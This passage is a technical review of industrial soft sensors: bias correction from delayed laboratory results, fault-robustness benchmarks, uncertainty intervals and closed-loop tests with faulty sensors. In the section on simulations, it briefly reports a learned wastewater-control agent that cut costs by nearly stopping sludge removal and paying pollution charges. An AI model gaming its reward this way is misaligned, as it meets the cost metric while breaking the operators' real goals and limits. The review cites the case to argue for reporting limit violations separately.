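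Quelhas and Pinto illustrate the doubling with a simulated refinery debutanizer, where the soft sensor could not detect changes in the feed. Updating brought the average error to zero but spread the individual errors more widely. They drew each operating condition at random, independently of the previous one, so the last error did not help predict the next. Real feed changes and instrument faults usually last longer than one such condition.

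Updating can be worthwhile when differences persist from one result to the next. If *ρ* is the correlation between successive differences, a full update gives a variance of 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*), which is below *σ*² when *ρ* exceeds 0.5. For a partial update with gain *K*, the threshold is 1 / (3 − *K*), or about 0.38 for *K* = 0.35, if the correlation falls by the same factor with each further result. A plant can calculate *ρ* from its laboratory records before it chooses a gain.

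The extra scatter also raises the 99% back-off, which was 2.3 kPa for an estimate with a random error of 1 kPa. If the laboratory's random error is 0.5 kPa and all these errors are independent, the differences between the laboratory results and the estimates have a variance of 1.25 kPa². The back-off then rises to 2.6 kPa with *K* = 0.35 and to 3.5 kPa with *K* = 1. An engineer who turns on full updating (*K* = 1) and leaves the back-off at 2.3 kPa makes violations more likely, unless the errors persist from one sample to the next.

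### Separating a bias from scatter

King regards the usual bias update as flawed because it treats random error and lasting error alike. His alternative is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a running total of the differences between the laboratory results and the soft sensor's estimates. Random differences largely cancel, so a plot of the total is noisy but level. A constant error adds the same amount every time, so the plot slopes by the amount of the bias with each result.

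In an example with 20 consecutive results, King measured the slope over the last six and applied it as a single correction. He defends the wait for six results by pointing out that an update with *K* = 0.35 would have made only 92% of the correction by then. He also thinks fewer results would probably be enough.

The method is not much better at averaging out noise. A least-squares slope through six points is a weighted average of the last five differences, and its variance of 0.211*σ*² is practically the same as the 0.212*σ*² of the bias with *K* = 0.35. If engineers recalculated the slope after every result, it would correct 14% of a new error after the first result and all of it after the fifth, while the bias would correct 35% and 88%. A slope through three points is the average of the last two differences. It would correct the whole error after 28 hours on the butane column, but its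 variance is 0.5*σ*².

The main advantage is that an engineer can check for a bias before changing the soft sensor. While the plot is level, the engineer leaves the sensor unchanged, so random laboratory error does not affect it. A large bias shows quickly, but a small one takes longer. If the differences have a variance of 1.25, a bias of 0.5 kPa needs about 20 results to reach two standard errors, which takes ten days on the butane column.

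Conditions may not stay constant for that long. Liu and colleagues counted seven significantly different crude oils in one month at the Singapore refinery, or at least one change every five days on average. If each change gives the soft sensor a new error, a correction that takes 76 hours lasts more than half the average time between changes.

### Correction from an online analyser

An analyser gives many more results than a laboratory, but the soft sensor responds to a change in the process before the analyser does. The soft sensor and the analyser therefore disagree during every disturbance, even if both are accurate.

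Suppose the butane column had an analyser with a dead time of 45 minutes and a new result every 10 minutes. The true vapour pressure rises from 57 to 60 kPa, and the soft sensor follows at once. The next four analyser results are still 57 kPa. If the software compares each of them with the current estimate, a bias update with *K* = 0.35 lowers the estimate by 2.5 kPa in 40 minutes. The optimizer then receives an estimate of 57.5 kPa, although the column is already at its limit.

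King's remedy is dynamic compensation. Engineers change the process in a step test and record how the soft sensor and the analyser respond. The software then copies the estimate, delays the copy by the difference in dead time, and passes it through a lead-lag filter, which reshapes its response to match the analyser's. It uses this copy only for the comparison, and the optimizer still gets the undelayed estimate. In the example, the software would compare the analyser's 57 with the estimate from 45 minutes earlier, also 57, and make no correction.

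A batch analyser's output stays at the last result until the next one arrives, so the software can count one result several times. King's scheme has a filter parameter that engineers can set close to 1 for a continuous analyser and at 0.7 or less for a batch analyser, but he prefers to update only when the analyser signals a new reading.

Compensation is harder when the soft sensor's inputs respond at different speeds. In a distillation column, a disturbance reaches the trays nearest its source first, so no single delay fits disturbances from both the top and the bottom. King would drop the input that causes the difficulty and accept a less accurate estimate.

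### Delays that vary

Fixed compensation fails if the delay changes. In *Soft Sensor Design for Restricted Variable Sampling Time*, Griesing-Scheiwe, Shardt and colleagues (2020) simulated a stirred chemical reactor for 100 minutes. The simulation sampled the concentration every 3 to 5 minutes and delivered each result 1 to 2 minutes late. A standard bias update that assumed a fixed interval of 4 minutes made the estimate oscillate more and more widely, because it often compared values from different times. Assuming 3 or 5 minutes gave similar results.

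The modified update from Griesing-Scheiwe and colleagues followed the concentration well. It starts from the average of the biases 3, 4 and 5 minutes earlier and adds one third of the new difference. Part of the remedy is therefore a lower gain, close to King's 0.35. They prove that the estimate converges if the delay is always shorter than the sampling interval and the longest interval is less than twice the shortest. The butane column normally meets both conditions, but one missed sample stretches the interval from 12 to 24 hours, which violates the second condition. The test was open-loop, so no controller acted on the estimate, and they call for closed-loop tests.

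Newer methods keep more information from the time of sampling. Hellmann, Wilms and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial to Multirate Extended Kalman Filter Design*, use a Kalman filter, which combines a process model with measurements and weights each by its uncertainty. When an operator takes a sample, the filter stores a copy of its estimated state. When the result arrives, the filter compares it with the stored copy and uses the correlation between the stored and present states to correct the present one. This works even if the delay isn't known in advance or results return in a different order from the samples.

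A filter that corrects its estimates with late laboratory results was tested on a simulated agricultural biogas plant over 14 days, with delays of up to 36 hours for acetic acid and 24 hours for nitrogen. It estimated acetic acid better than holding the last laboratory value did. Longer delays did not critically harm the estimates. Errors in the process model and in the starting values mattered more than measurement noise. Correcting earlier was not always better. One acid result was too high when the estimate was also too high, so the correction made the estimate worse.

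This is encouraging, but the online instruments in the simulation had only random noise and no bias, so their readings stayed useful during the delay. A thermocouple that reads 2°C high would give the filter wrong temperatures for the whole 16 hours. The filter also needed careful tuning. Hellmann and colleagues tried 10,000 settings, and only about the best 5% performed clearly better than the rest.

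Material also takes time to move between parts of a plant, so readings with the same timestamp may describe different material. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Delay-Guided Attention for Quality Prediction in Multistage Manufacturing*, trained a network to estimate these lags, which change over time, and use them in its predictions. On data recorded every 15 minutes at a liquid sugar plant, the network explained 67% of the variation in the final product variable, compared with 61% for the best competing method. The plant's real lags are unknown, so the researchers tested the lag estimates separately by adding artificial delays of up to 75 minutes to the data. The network recovered the main delays, with errors mostly where the delay changed, which is also when a fixed time shift is least reliable.

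### Fast or cautious correction

Correcting a lasting fault cautiously lets the error continue for longer. In the butane example, the excess over the limit, summed hour by hour, is more than twice as large with *K* = 0.35 as with *K* = 1. A fast correction mainly adds noise when the errors do not last.

A recent comparison supports caution in making corrections from late results. *Training on the Future* (Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini, 2026) tested methods that correct forecasts as true values arrive, using data on electricity, traffic, weather and transformers. One method adds a running average of recent errors to the forecast, much like a bias update. Even with the shortest realistic delay, it was less accurate than no correction in 4 of 10 combinations of dataset and forecasting model. The best speed of correction fell as the true values became older. On one transformer dataset, longer delays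 made most of the methods significantly worse than no correction. An exception was a method that gave more weight to the original forecast as its own forecast became less accurate.

These are forecasting problems, and no optimizer was exploiting the errors, so the numbers do not carry over to a plant, but a warning about testing does. When Fentazi and colleagues let the running average use true values before they would have existed, its results looked much better. With a realistic delay, its squared error on one dataset was 83% to 110% higher. An engineer who replays plant history to choose *K* should therefore make each laboratory result available from the time it arrived, not from the time the sample was taken.

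In *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) leave a soft sensor unchanged and add a limited correction to its output, based on delayed laboratory results, process signals, and a language model's reading of shift logs and maintenance records. A "risk gate" shrinks the correction toward zero when the evidence is weak. They tested the system on scenarios for a thickener, a tank where solids settle out of mine waste, at a plant in Nanjing. For changes that barely showed in the instrument readings, such as a failure in chemical dosing, the full system cut the average error by 20%.

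Without the risk gate, the same system cut the error for hidden changes by 77%. But for changes that the instruments did show, removing the gate made the estimates 9% worse than no correction. The gate prevented this small harm but gave up the large benefit for hidden changes. Most of the improvement came from the laboratory results and process signals. The language model contributed little, since replacing its starting guess with a neutral one raised the error for hidden changes by less than 1%.

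A single gain cannot suit both lasting faults and random scatter, but on the butane column the direction of a wrong correction matters. Correcting fully to a laboratory result that is wrongly high wastes steam until the next result, while correcting fully to one that is wrongly low lets the optimizer exceed the limit. The plant could therefore correct fully and at once when a result raises the estimate, and slowly when a result lowers it. Random scatter would then push the estimate up on average, so this protection would also waste some steam.

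A large difference between the laboratory result and the soft sensor's estimate, in either direction, justifies a second sample. If the first result arrives at hour 16 and an operator resamples immediately, the second arrives at hour 20 instead of hour 28. If the two results agree, they are good evidence of a lasting error, and the plant can correct all of it without waiting until hour 76.

### What the optimizer should do between results

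Between results, the optimizer can keep moving the setpoint away from the limit, but its permitted range should allow only a small move toward the limit, such as 0.3°C, or about 0.45 kPa. This range must be measured from the setpoint in force when an operator took the last accepted sample, because the optimizer may have kept moving the setpoint for another four hours by the time the result arrives.

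The allowance should not renew automatically with every laboratory result. If the result is above 60 kPa, the optimizer should raise the setpoint regardless of the partly corrected estimate. If the result differs from the estimate by more than normal scatter, the optimizer should stop moving toward the limit until a second sample explains the difference.

The age of the last accepted sample also needs a limit. On the butane column it never exceeds 16 hours in normal operation, so an age of 18 hours means a result is missing. The optimizer could then stop cutting steam and, after a further wait, move the setpoint back to a safer value. It should respond the same way as soon as the feed changes or a transmitter is replaced, because the last sample no longer shows whether the soft sensor is right.

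Plant staff should also watch the accumulated bias. A bias that grows to 2 kPa may keep the estimate accurate while hiding a failing thermocouple, so it should trigger an inspection as well as a correction.

These rules slow the optimizer down. If the column could safely run 2°C cooler, an optimizer allowed to move 0.3°C per laboratory result would need seven results, or three and a half days, to get there. Sampling every 4 hours would cut that to just over a day, so operators can weigh the cost of the extra laboratory work against the steam saved.

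## Tests of soft sensors with faulty inputs

On the butane column, up to 16 hours can pass before a laboratory result shows that an estimate is wrong. The size of the error during that time depends partly on how the soft sensor responds to a faulty input. Researchers measure this response by adding a fault to recorded inputs for which the correct output is known, then recalculating the estimate. No controller acts on the recalculated estimate, so any change in its error comes from the fault alone.

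### The MuViS-C benchmark

The MuViS-C benchmark in Brandt, Puetz and colleagues' *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) applies the same faults to soft sensors from six fields. It extends *MuViS* (2026), which tested soft sensors only on clean data. Two of the nine datasets cover air pollution in Beijing, and three cover the sideways speed of race cars. The others cover battery charge, heart rate, tyre temperature and a simulated chemical plant. Each soft sensor receives a short window of readings from 6 to 33 inputs and estimates one quantity.

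The benchmark damages one input at a time with one of ten faults:

- a constant offset
- random noise
- a scaling error, either constant or growing through the window
- a drift, either steady or accelerating
- occasional spikes
- saturation, which either cuts off extreme readings or compresses them
- a reading stuck at one value

Each fault has 20 severities, from 0.05 to 1. The benchmark expresses every input in standard deviations from its training average, and an offset of severity 1 is three standard deviations. The chemical plant has 33 inputs, which gives 10 × 33 × 20 = 6,600 tests of each model.

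A thermocouple that reads 2°C high would have a severity of 0.33 if the tray temperature normally had a standard deviation of 2°C. If a tight control loop keeps that standard deviation to 0.2°C, the same error equals ten standard deviations, far beyond the benchmark's worst case. The benchmark's drifts grow from zero to full size within one window of 20 to 512 readings. A thermocouple that drifts over months has almost the same error throughout a window, so the offset tests represent this fault better than the drift tests do.

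Brandt and colleagues report three measures:

- *Mean performance under corruption* is the average error over all faults, inputs and severities. The error is a root-mean-square, which gives large misses extra weight.
- *Relative performance under corruption* is that average divided by the error on clean data, so 1 means no degradation.
- *Baseline crossing severity* is the lowest severity at which any fault on any input makes the soft sensor no better than always predicting the training average.

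A soft sensor can score well on the relative measure by hardly using its inputs. A program that always predicts the average would get a perfect 1. All three measures score overestimates and underestimates the same, but on the butane column only an underestimate leads the optimizer past the limit.

### Accuracy and robustness

In 75 of the 81 combinations of nine models and nine datasets, at least one fault made the soft sensor no better than predicting the average. In 19 of them, this happened at the lowest fault severity. Across all models, stuck readings raised the error by 92% and constant offsets by 81%. A form of saturation had the smallest effect, raising the error by 7%.

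ModernTCN, a convolutional network, was the most accurate model on clean data, coming first on six of the nine datasets. It also degraded the most, with an average error under faults 2.1 times its clean error. For tyre temperature, the ratio was 4.8, and its error under faults was the highest of any model. For heart rate, it was still the most accurate model under faults, with its error rising from 2.4 to 5.3 beats per minute while the next best model averaged 9.7. A plant choosing a soft sensor therefore needs to know the actual error under faults as well as its ratio to the clean error.

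XGBoost and CatBoost, which combine many small decision trees, held up well without special training, with errors rising by 28% and 39%. Zong and colleagues tested seven unmodified soft sensors in thickener scenarios with a biased pressure reading, a wrongly scaled flow and a delayed pressure signal. XGBoost's average error was only 9% higher than in a normal run, while the errors of the other six models were 5 to 180 times higher. But when the plant itself changed in ways that barely showed in the readings, all seven models failed by about the same amount, and XGBoost's error was almost 500 times its normal value. The normal errors were so small that the scenarios probably came from a simulator, so these ratios may not apply to a real thickener.

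Much of the trees' robustness probably comes from comparing each input with fixed thresholds. An error changes the estimate only if it pushes a reading across a threshold, and once the reading is past the last one, a larger error has no further effect.

Unfortunately, the same is true of a real change in the plant. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) trained models to predict the heating load of simulated buildings with glazing ratios up to 25%, then tested them at 40%. The observed average at 40% was 25.4 kWh per square metre, but two tree-based models still predicted 22.8, the value they had learned for 25%. A tree-based soft sensor fitted to vapour pressures between 50 and 56 kPa could similarly stay near 56 kPa however cool the tray became, and so never reach the 60 kPa limit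 at which the optimizer should stop.

### The simulated chemical plant

The dataset most like a refinery soft sensor is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use to test control and fault detection. The soft sensor estimates one concentration from 33 inputs. This was the easiest of the nine datasets by the relative measure, since six of the nine models lost 1% or less. Yet every model became no better than the average under some fault, and two models, ModernTCN and a network trained specifically to resist faults, did so at the lowest severity.

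An average over 33 inputs can hide a model's serious weakness to faults in one of them. XGBoost's error rose by an average of only 0.7%, but if one input accounted for the entire increase, faults in that input raised the error by 33 × 0.7%, or about 23%.

The soft sensors were also not very accurate even with clean inputs. Brandt and colleagues' figures imply that their errors were then only 9% to 24% below the error of always predicting the average. XGBoost was at the better end of that range, and a 31% rise in its error erased that advantage. So an accuracy loss of under 1% on this dataset is weak evidence that a soft sensor would stay accurate with faulty inputs in a plant where its estimates are useful.

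The lowest severity, 0.05, is a small disturbance for most faults. For a stuck reading, however, it means that the value is stuck close to the training average, so the soft sensor has already lost all the information that input normally provides. A failure at this severity could therefore come from a stuck reading, and doesn't necessarily show that the model is sensitive to tiny errors.

### Training soft sensors for faults

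Brandt and colleagues also tried three training methods on the same transformer, a network that weighs readings from different times against each other. *Sensor dropout* hides randomly chosen inputs during training. *Adversarial training* adds small changes to the inputs, chosen to increase the error as much as possible. *Repair pretraining* first trains the network to reconstruct damaged inputs, then fits the soft sensor on top of what it has learned.

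The table compares each model with the plain transformer, averaged over the nine datasets. The percentages follow from Brandt and colleagues' published averages.

| Model | Error on clean data | Average error with faults | Error with faults ÷ clean error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain transformer | – | – | 1.72 |
| With sensor dropout | +27% | +10% | 1.48 |
| With adversarial training | +33% | −3% | 1.25 |
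| With repair pretraining | +20% | −11% | 1.27 |
| XGBoost | +9% | −19% | 1.28 |
| CatBoost | −2% | −21% | 1.39 |

Every method made the transformer less accurate on clean data, although not on every dataset. Sensor dropout improved the ratio in the last column mainly by raising the clean error, and it also raised the error with faults. Repair pretraining reduced the error with faults, but it trained the model on offsets and noise, which are also in the test. CatBoost was more accurate than all three on both clean and faulty data.

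Sensor dropout is much more useful when the plant knows which input is bad. When software replaces that input with its training average, the error of the transformer with dropout is 3.4% above its clean error, compared with 72% for the plain transformer. The transformer with dropout also had the smallest loss on all nine datasets. Replacing the input did not fix the problem for models trained without dropout. XGBoost's error was 36% above its clean error with the bad input replaced, and 28% above it with the faults left in place, averaged over all fault types and severities. Removing a mildly faulty reading can therefore do more harm than keeping it.

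This result assumes that the plant detects every fault without false alarms and that the remaining inputs contain enough information. The butane column's soft sensor has only two inputs. If the average replaces its tray temperature, the estimate no longer responds when the tray cools. With sensor dropout, a soft sensor that uses several tray temperatures could lose one and still respond. This weakens Weaver's case for using few inputs.

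The choice of inputs may also affect a soft sensor's stability. In *Causal Feature Selection Framework for Stable Soft Sensor Modeling*, Chen, Li and Zio (2026) choose inputs by estimating how strongly each one influences the target and after what delay. In two industrial cases, keeping only the inputs that influence the target directly cut the error in the worst scenario by 7.7% compared with also keeping those that influence it indirectly.

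### Checking inputs against plant documents

Software can try to repair a bad reading before it reaches the soft sensor, instead of making the soft sensor tolerate it. The software needs other instruments to compare the reading with, and correlation is a poor way to choose them. Two readings may move together because they come from the same instrument, or because software calculates one from the other. In either case they will agree even when both are wrong.

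Zong, Jia and He (2026), in *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference*, use a language model to choose better comparisons. Their method works as follows:

1. Before training, a language model reads the available variable names, units, sampling periods and process descriptions. For each variable it writes a description of where the value comes from, whether software derives it from others, and which instruments could check it independently.
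2. A second program turns each description into a list of 128 numbers, so that software can compare meanings numerically.
3. With data from normal operation, the software learns to predict each instrument's reading from up to six recent readings of others. It never uses the instrument's own reading. The prediction serves as the reference.
4. On separate clean data, the software measures how far each reading normally lies from its reference. A reference that normally fits well gets a high reliability.
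5. In operation, the software compares the current difference with its normal size and subtracts the typical disagreement among the other instruments. If many readings move at once, it assumes that the plant has changed and leaves them alone.
6. If the remaining conflict is larger than 95% of those in the clean data, the software moves the reading part of the way to its reference. Rarer conflicts and more reliable references produce larger corrections.

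The language model takes no part in the last two steps, so it cannot insert a wrong value during operation. The added calculation takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

The software moves a reading part of the way towards its reference, by a fraction equal to the reference's reliability times the correction strength. Suppose the butane column's thermocouple reads 94°C and its reference is 92°C. The reference normally lies about 0.5°C from the reading, or a quarter of a standard deviation of 2°C, so its reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If the conflict between the two is larger than 99% of conflicts in the clean data, the correction strength is (0.99 − 0.95) / 0.05 = 0.8. The software then moves the reading by 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the difference, to 92.7°C, which reduces the error in the estimated vapour pressure from 3 to about 1.1 kPa.

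Zong and colleagues tested the method with eight neural networks on ladle heating at a steel plant, the thickener, and a simulated penicillin fermentation. It reduced the average error by 80.3% with injected faults and by 30.7% on the original test data, which they call the "real test".

"Real" here means only that the researchers injected no faults, since a third of the comparisons use simulated penicillin batches. Averaged across the networks, the reductions were about 39% for the ladles, 9% for the thickener and 44% for penicillin. These gains do not show that the original readings were wrong, because nobody knows the true values and the correction may help in other ways, such as by smoothing the inputs. The comparison also included no tree-based models, which were much less sensitive to faulty inputs in other tests. The method's advantage over a good tree-based soft sensor is therefore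 unknown and could be much smaller than 80%.

The method depends on accurate instrument descriptions, and Zong and colleagues name this dependence as its main limit. They tested it with descriptions assigned to the wrong instruments, but not with outdated plant documents. The table gives the average error in penicillin concentration with injected faults, for two of the networks.

| How the software chose its references | ModernTCN | Transformer |
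|---|---:|---:|
| No correction | 3.28 | 2.94 |
| Descriptions assigned to the wrong instruments | 2.64 | 1.56 |
| Basic variable information only | 2.09 | 0.99 |
| Correlation | 1.82 | 1.27 |
| Correct descriptions | 0.93 | 0.66 |

Wrong descriptions made the correction much weaker, but still better than none. This is probably because a badly chosen reference fits poorly even in normal operation, so the software rates its reliability as low and corrects less.

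That protection would not work against a more realistic mistake. Suppose the plant's drawings show a separate tube for each of three pressure transmitters, but two of them share one. In normal operation all three readings agree, so the references get a high reliability. If the shared tube plugs, the two frozen readings still agree with each other, and the software may pull the only correct reading toward them. Shuffled descriptions do not test this case, because the error in the drawings becomes visible only during the fault. Plant staff would have to check the piping to find the error earlier.

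Even with the right descriptions, the method did not correct every fault. For one network examined more closely on the penicillin data, it reduced the error in 46 of 47 cases. The exception was a bias in the temperature reading, the fault that matters most on the butane column. This is only one case, but it is a reason to test each important instrument separately instead of relying on the average.

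### Estimates that state their own uncertainty

A soft sensor could also report how uncertain its estimate is, so that the optimizer can stop when the uncertainty is large. There are several ways to calculate this:

- An *ensemble* is a group of models fitted to the same data. The more their estimates differ, the higher the uncertainty.
- A *Gaussian process* gives a wider range for inputs that are farther from its training data.
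- *Conformal prediction* measures a model's errors on past data kept out of training. It then adds a margin wide enough to cover a chosen share of them, such as 95%.
- A *distance check* marks the estimate uncertain when the inputs are too far from the training data.

Ensembles, Gaussian processes, distance checks and conformal intervals can all fail to give a warning when a thermocouple drifts. Suppose the tray is at 92°C but the thermocouple reads 94°C, and both temperatures are common in the training data. The models in the ensemble have all learned to predict 57 kPa at 94°C, so they agree. The Gaussian process has many training points near 94°C, so its predicted range is narrow, and the distance check finds nothing unusual. If 95% of past errors were below 1.6 kPa, the conformal interval runs from 55.4 to 58.6 kPa, while the true vapour pressure is 60 kPa. The interval's guarantee holds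 only if new data come from the same conditions as the past data, and the drift has changed those conditions. A soft sensor with more inputs has a better chance of revealing the drift, because the faulty reading may form an unusual combination with the others.

The spread between repeated runs of a language model can also fail to reveal a faulty reading, because every run starts from the same readings and the fault can shift all the answers together. *A Soft Sensor Method with Uncertainty-Awareness and Self-Explanation* (2025) uses this spread as its measure of uncertainty. On its data from penicillin and polypropylene production, a narrow spread went with accurate estimates.

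Lawal and colleagues measured how often such intervals fail. They tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, using intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. When the test data were randomly sampled from the same conditions as the training data, the conformal intervals contained at least 94.6% of the true values on every dataset. When the test data came from new conditions, such as the hottest quarter of a power plant's operating hours, the average share fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an interval.

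The closest case to a drifting instrument was a set of gas sensors beside a road in Italy. Lawal and colleagues trained models on data from before December 2004 to estimate carbon monoxide from the sensors' signals, then tested them on the following months. On any single input, at most 1.6% of the new readings lay outside the training range, so a range check would have flagged few of them. But winter weather and ageing sensors had changed the relation between the signals and the gas, though the data cannot show how much each contributed. From December to March, a Gaussian process's intervals contained only 69% to 74% of the true values each month, an ensemble's 77% to 84%, and one conformal method's 86% to 93%. All of the methods had reached at least 93% on held-out data from before December, so that test did not reveal the problem.

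Another conformal method in the test can withhold an interval when too few past readings resemble the current ones. It withheld intervals for 68% of the winter readings, and the intervals it gave contained 95% of the true values. On the five datasets with conditions entirely outside the training range, it withheld 98%. An optimizer that stopped whenever an interval was withheld would rarely run in such conditions, but withholding is reasonable when the past data contain no relevant errors from which to estimate an interval. The method detects unfamiliar inputs, so it may not withhold intervals when a thermocouple drifts but its readings still look ordinary.

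Wide intervals can be equally unhelpful. On a ship-engine dataset, the intervals from one Gaussian process contained every true value but were twice as wide as the whole range of the quantity. For the butane column, an interval wider than the distance between normal operation and the limit would stop the optimizer permanently.

Intervals can also be too narrow when engineers calibrate them on data too similar to the training data. Lawal and colleagues tested conformal methods on simulated aircraft engines. When they calibrated on random readings from the training engines instead of on engines the model had not trained on, the intervals were 10% to 30% narrower, and the share of true values they contained on new engines fell by 2 to 6 percentage points. Minute-by-minute plant data probably have the same problem, since neighbouring readings are nearly identical. Whole weeks or production runs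 held out from training make a fairer calibration set.

In *Reliable Piezoresistive Strain Sensing Through Physical Limits and Uncertainty Monitoring* (2026), adding known physical operating limits to a Gaussian process for a soft strain sensor raised its detection of out-of-range conditions from 40% to 95%, with no false alarms in normal use. This approach can help when a faulty reading exceeds a physical limit, but a tray temperature of 94°C does not.

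Tests on process data rarely isolate instrument drift. *Conformal Prediction-Driven Adaptive Sampling for Digital Water Twins* (2025) obtained 90.1% coverage for a 90% target on a simulated water network, but left sensor drift and delays to future work. In *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*, Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026) used data from about 1,200 real batches of a chemical that Merck made over five years. During that time, a supplier moved its production, and equipment and materials changed gradually. Retraining the model every five batches, or about every ten days, worked best under both sudden and gradual change. The researchers added conformal intervals so staff could see whether the whole range of likely results lay within the control limits.

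Like a bias update, retraining can hide a drifting thermocouple, because the model learns the relation between the faulty reading and the correct laboratory result. When a technician replaces the thermocouple, the retrained model is wrong in the other direction. Whoever maintains the soft sensor therefore needs the record of instrument changes.

An instrument's calibration history can also be used to estimate its uncertainty. *Not all those who drift are lost* (2025) fits a Gaussian process to a sensor's past calibrations to predict how its response has changed since the last one. The estimated uncertainty can then grow with time even if every reading looks normal, and staff can calibrate the most uncertain sensors more often. For a thermocouple that has drifted by up to 2°C a year, the soft sensor could allow for an error of 1°C, or 1.5 kPa, six months after calibration. This would not cover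 a sudden fault or a drift unlike earlier ones.

### Simultaneous faults and the missing controller

Plant faults often affect several inputs together, for example when one plugged tube serves two transmitters. MuViS-C damages only one input at a time, so its results may be too favourable to models that rely on the remaining inputs. Brandt and colleagues plan to add tests with several faulty sensors at once.

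A related benchmark in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) damages up to half of the continuous inputs at once and includes timing errors, which MuViS-C lacks. Again, models that were accurate on clean data could degrade sharply. But these models forecast future values instead of estimating a present one, and the benchmark does not select the damaged inputs by shared cable, tube or power supply.

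*Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing* (2026) tests a force sensor for surgical robots with channels that fail together. The sensor has eight channels on four optical fibres, so one broken fibre disables two channels. The researchers train and test the network with those pairs missing, as well as with random channels missing. They also tell the network which values are real and which are placeholders. A plant could group its sensors by shared piping and wiring, then simulate the failure of each whole group. Such tests would be especially important for the measurement credibility method, because it deliberately does not correct widespread changes. When Zong and colleagues shifted 22 penicillin variables at once, the method made no correction to the one they examined.

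Replayed data also cannot change in response to the soft sensor's estimate. Windmann and colleagues exclude closed-loop effects, and the recorded inputs in MuViS-C stay the same however wrong the soft sensor becomes. For example, a frozen tray temperature reading does little harm in a replay of a steady afternoon, because the true temperature hardly moves either, but it is far more dangerous while an optimizer is cutting steam.

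## Simulations of optimizers and learned controllers with faulty sensors

Only a closed-loop test can show how a frozen reading misleads an optimizer that keeps adjusting the plant. In this test, a simulator calculates the plant's true state, adds a fault to a reading and passes the reading to the controller. The controller's adjustment changes the true state, which changes the next reading. Because the simulator records the true state, researchers can count violations that do not appear in the controller's inputs.

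Simulation studies need to report limit violations separately from the reward or operating cost. *Understanding the potential for reinforcement learning based WRRF control optimization* describes a learned agent on a standard wastewater simulator in which sludge disposal was the largest cost. The agent almost stopped removing sludge and incurred the charge for pollution instead, which was a success if judged by total cost alone.

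What the controller's output changes also matters. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) separates controllers into those that adjust another controller's gain, those that move an actuator such as a valve, and those that write setpoints. A controller that writes setpoints leaves the loops below it in place, with their own sensors and limits.

### Controllers that write setpoints

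One wastewater experiment has almost the same structure as the butane column. Bacteria in aerated tanks convert ammonium to nitrate, and supplying the air uses a lot of energy. In *Sensor bias impact on efficient aeration control during diurnal load variations*, Samuelsson, Olsson and colleagues (2021) simulated part of the Henriksdal plant in Stockholm. A conventional ammonium controller sends one oxygen setpoint, between 1 and 3.8 mg/L, to the oxygen controllers of three tank zones. The researchers added constant biases to five sensors, including ±1 mg/L for ammonium and oxygen, and compared the results with those from accurate sensors.

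When the ammonium sensor read 1 mg/L too high, the plant converted about 25% less ammonium per unit of oxygen supplied. The controller's target was 1 mg/L, so it was driving the true concentration toward zero, and it raised the oxygen setpoints to or near their maximum whenever the load peaked. (The paper's abstract attributes the loss to a sensor that reads too low, but its results and this mechanism both point to one that reads too high.) The loss is larger than the saving that such a controller should achieve over fixed oxygen setpoints, so fixed setpoints would have been better with that sensor. Samuelsson and colleagues estimated that a year's extra electricity would cost as much as the wages of eight full-time instrument technicians.

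A sensor that reads 1 mg/L too low is more dangerous. The true target becomes 2 mg/L, so more ammonium leaves the plant while aeration becomes more efficient. Staff who watched only the energy figures would see an improvement. The study did not check the simulated discharges against a permit, so it does not show how often this bias would cause a violation.

The researchers had expected the ammonium controller to compensate for a biased oxygen sensor by changing the oxygen setpoint, but the setpoint limits prevented this. If an oxygen sensor reads 1 mg/L low, setpoint limits of 1 and 3.8 mg/L correspond to true concentrations of 2 and 4.8 mg/L, and the tank gets too much air every night. Similarly, a limit on the butane column's reboiler setpoint restricts the true temperature only if the reboiler's sensor is accurate.

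Samuelsson and colleagues suggest tightening only the limit that the expected drift would make harmful. This requires knowing which way a sensor drifts. Without manual cleaning, an electrochemical oxygen sensor read about 1 mg/L low after a month, while an optical one read high by a similar amount after two weeks.

Santín, Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *Improving hierarchical ammonium control operation in wastewater treatment with non-ideal sensors*, simulated a similar controller whose ammonium readings were noisy and late. They filtered the readings, predicted the measurement error with linear regression or a neural network, and varied the controller's gain. The best results cut the squared error in the ammonium readings by 74% and the squared error in oxygen control by 88%. In ordinary units, the errors fell by about half and two thirds. Neither figure measures the effect on energy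 use or on meeting discharge limits.

Torraca Neto, Giraldo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Supervisory Control with Fuzzy-Logic Reward for Multistage Gas Compression*, trained a learned supervisor to make small changes to pressure and flow setpoints on a simulated offshore platform. They tested it with a sudden 20 kg/s rise in gas flow rather than a sensor fault. Total tracking error was about 54% lower than with fixed setpoints, but temperatures overshot more, especially at the third stage of the carbon dioxide compressor. The supervisor's 28 inputs include the discharge temperature of the fourth stage but not the third. Its training penalised high temperatures at both stages, so it had to infer the third-stage temperature from other readings. This may have contributed to the overshoot, and a biased sensor would make the inference harder.

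### Controllers that move equipment directly

In Luca, Simon-Várhelyi and colleagues (2025), *Fault detection and diagnosis of the wastewater nitrate and nitrite sensors*, a conventional controller adjusts the flow of a recycle stream to hold nitrate and nitrite at 0.01 mg/L in one tank. The simulator represents a plant that serves about 414,000 people in Cluj County, Romania. After 139 days without faults, the researchers ran each of five sensor faults separately for 20 days:

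- a constant bias of −0.0098 mg/L
- a steady downward drift
- a wrong gain of 0.3
- random errors of up to 0.06 mg/L
- a reading stuck at 0.01 mg/L

Luca and colleagues assessed both electricity costs and environmental effects, and one can improve while the other worsens. A low reading makes the controller recycle more water, which uses more energy for pumping but returns more nitrate to the tank where bacteria remove it.

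Because the stuck reading happened to equal the setpoint, the controller had no error to correct and held the recycle flow constant. If the reading had stuck at 0.005 mg/L instead, the controller would have increased the flow to its maximum. A test of a frozen sensor should therefore include stuck values above and below the setpoint.

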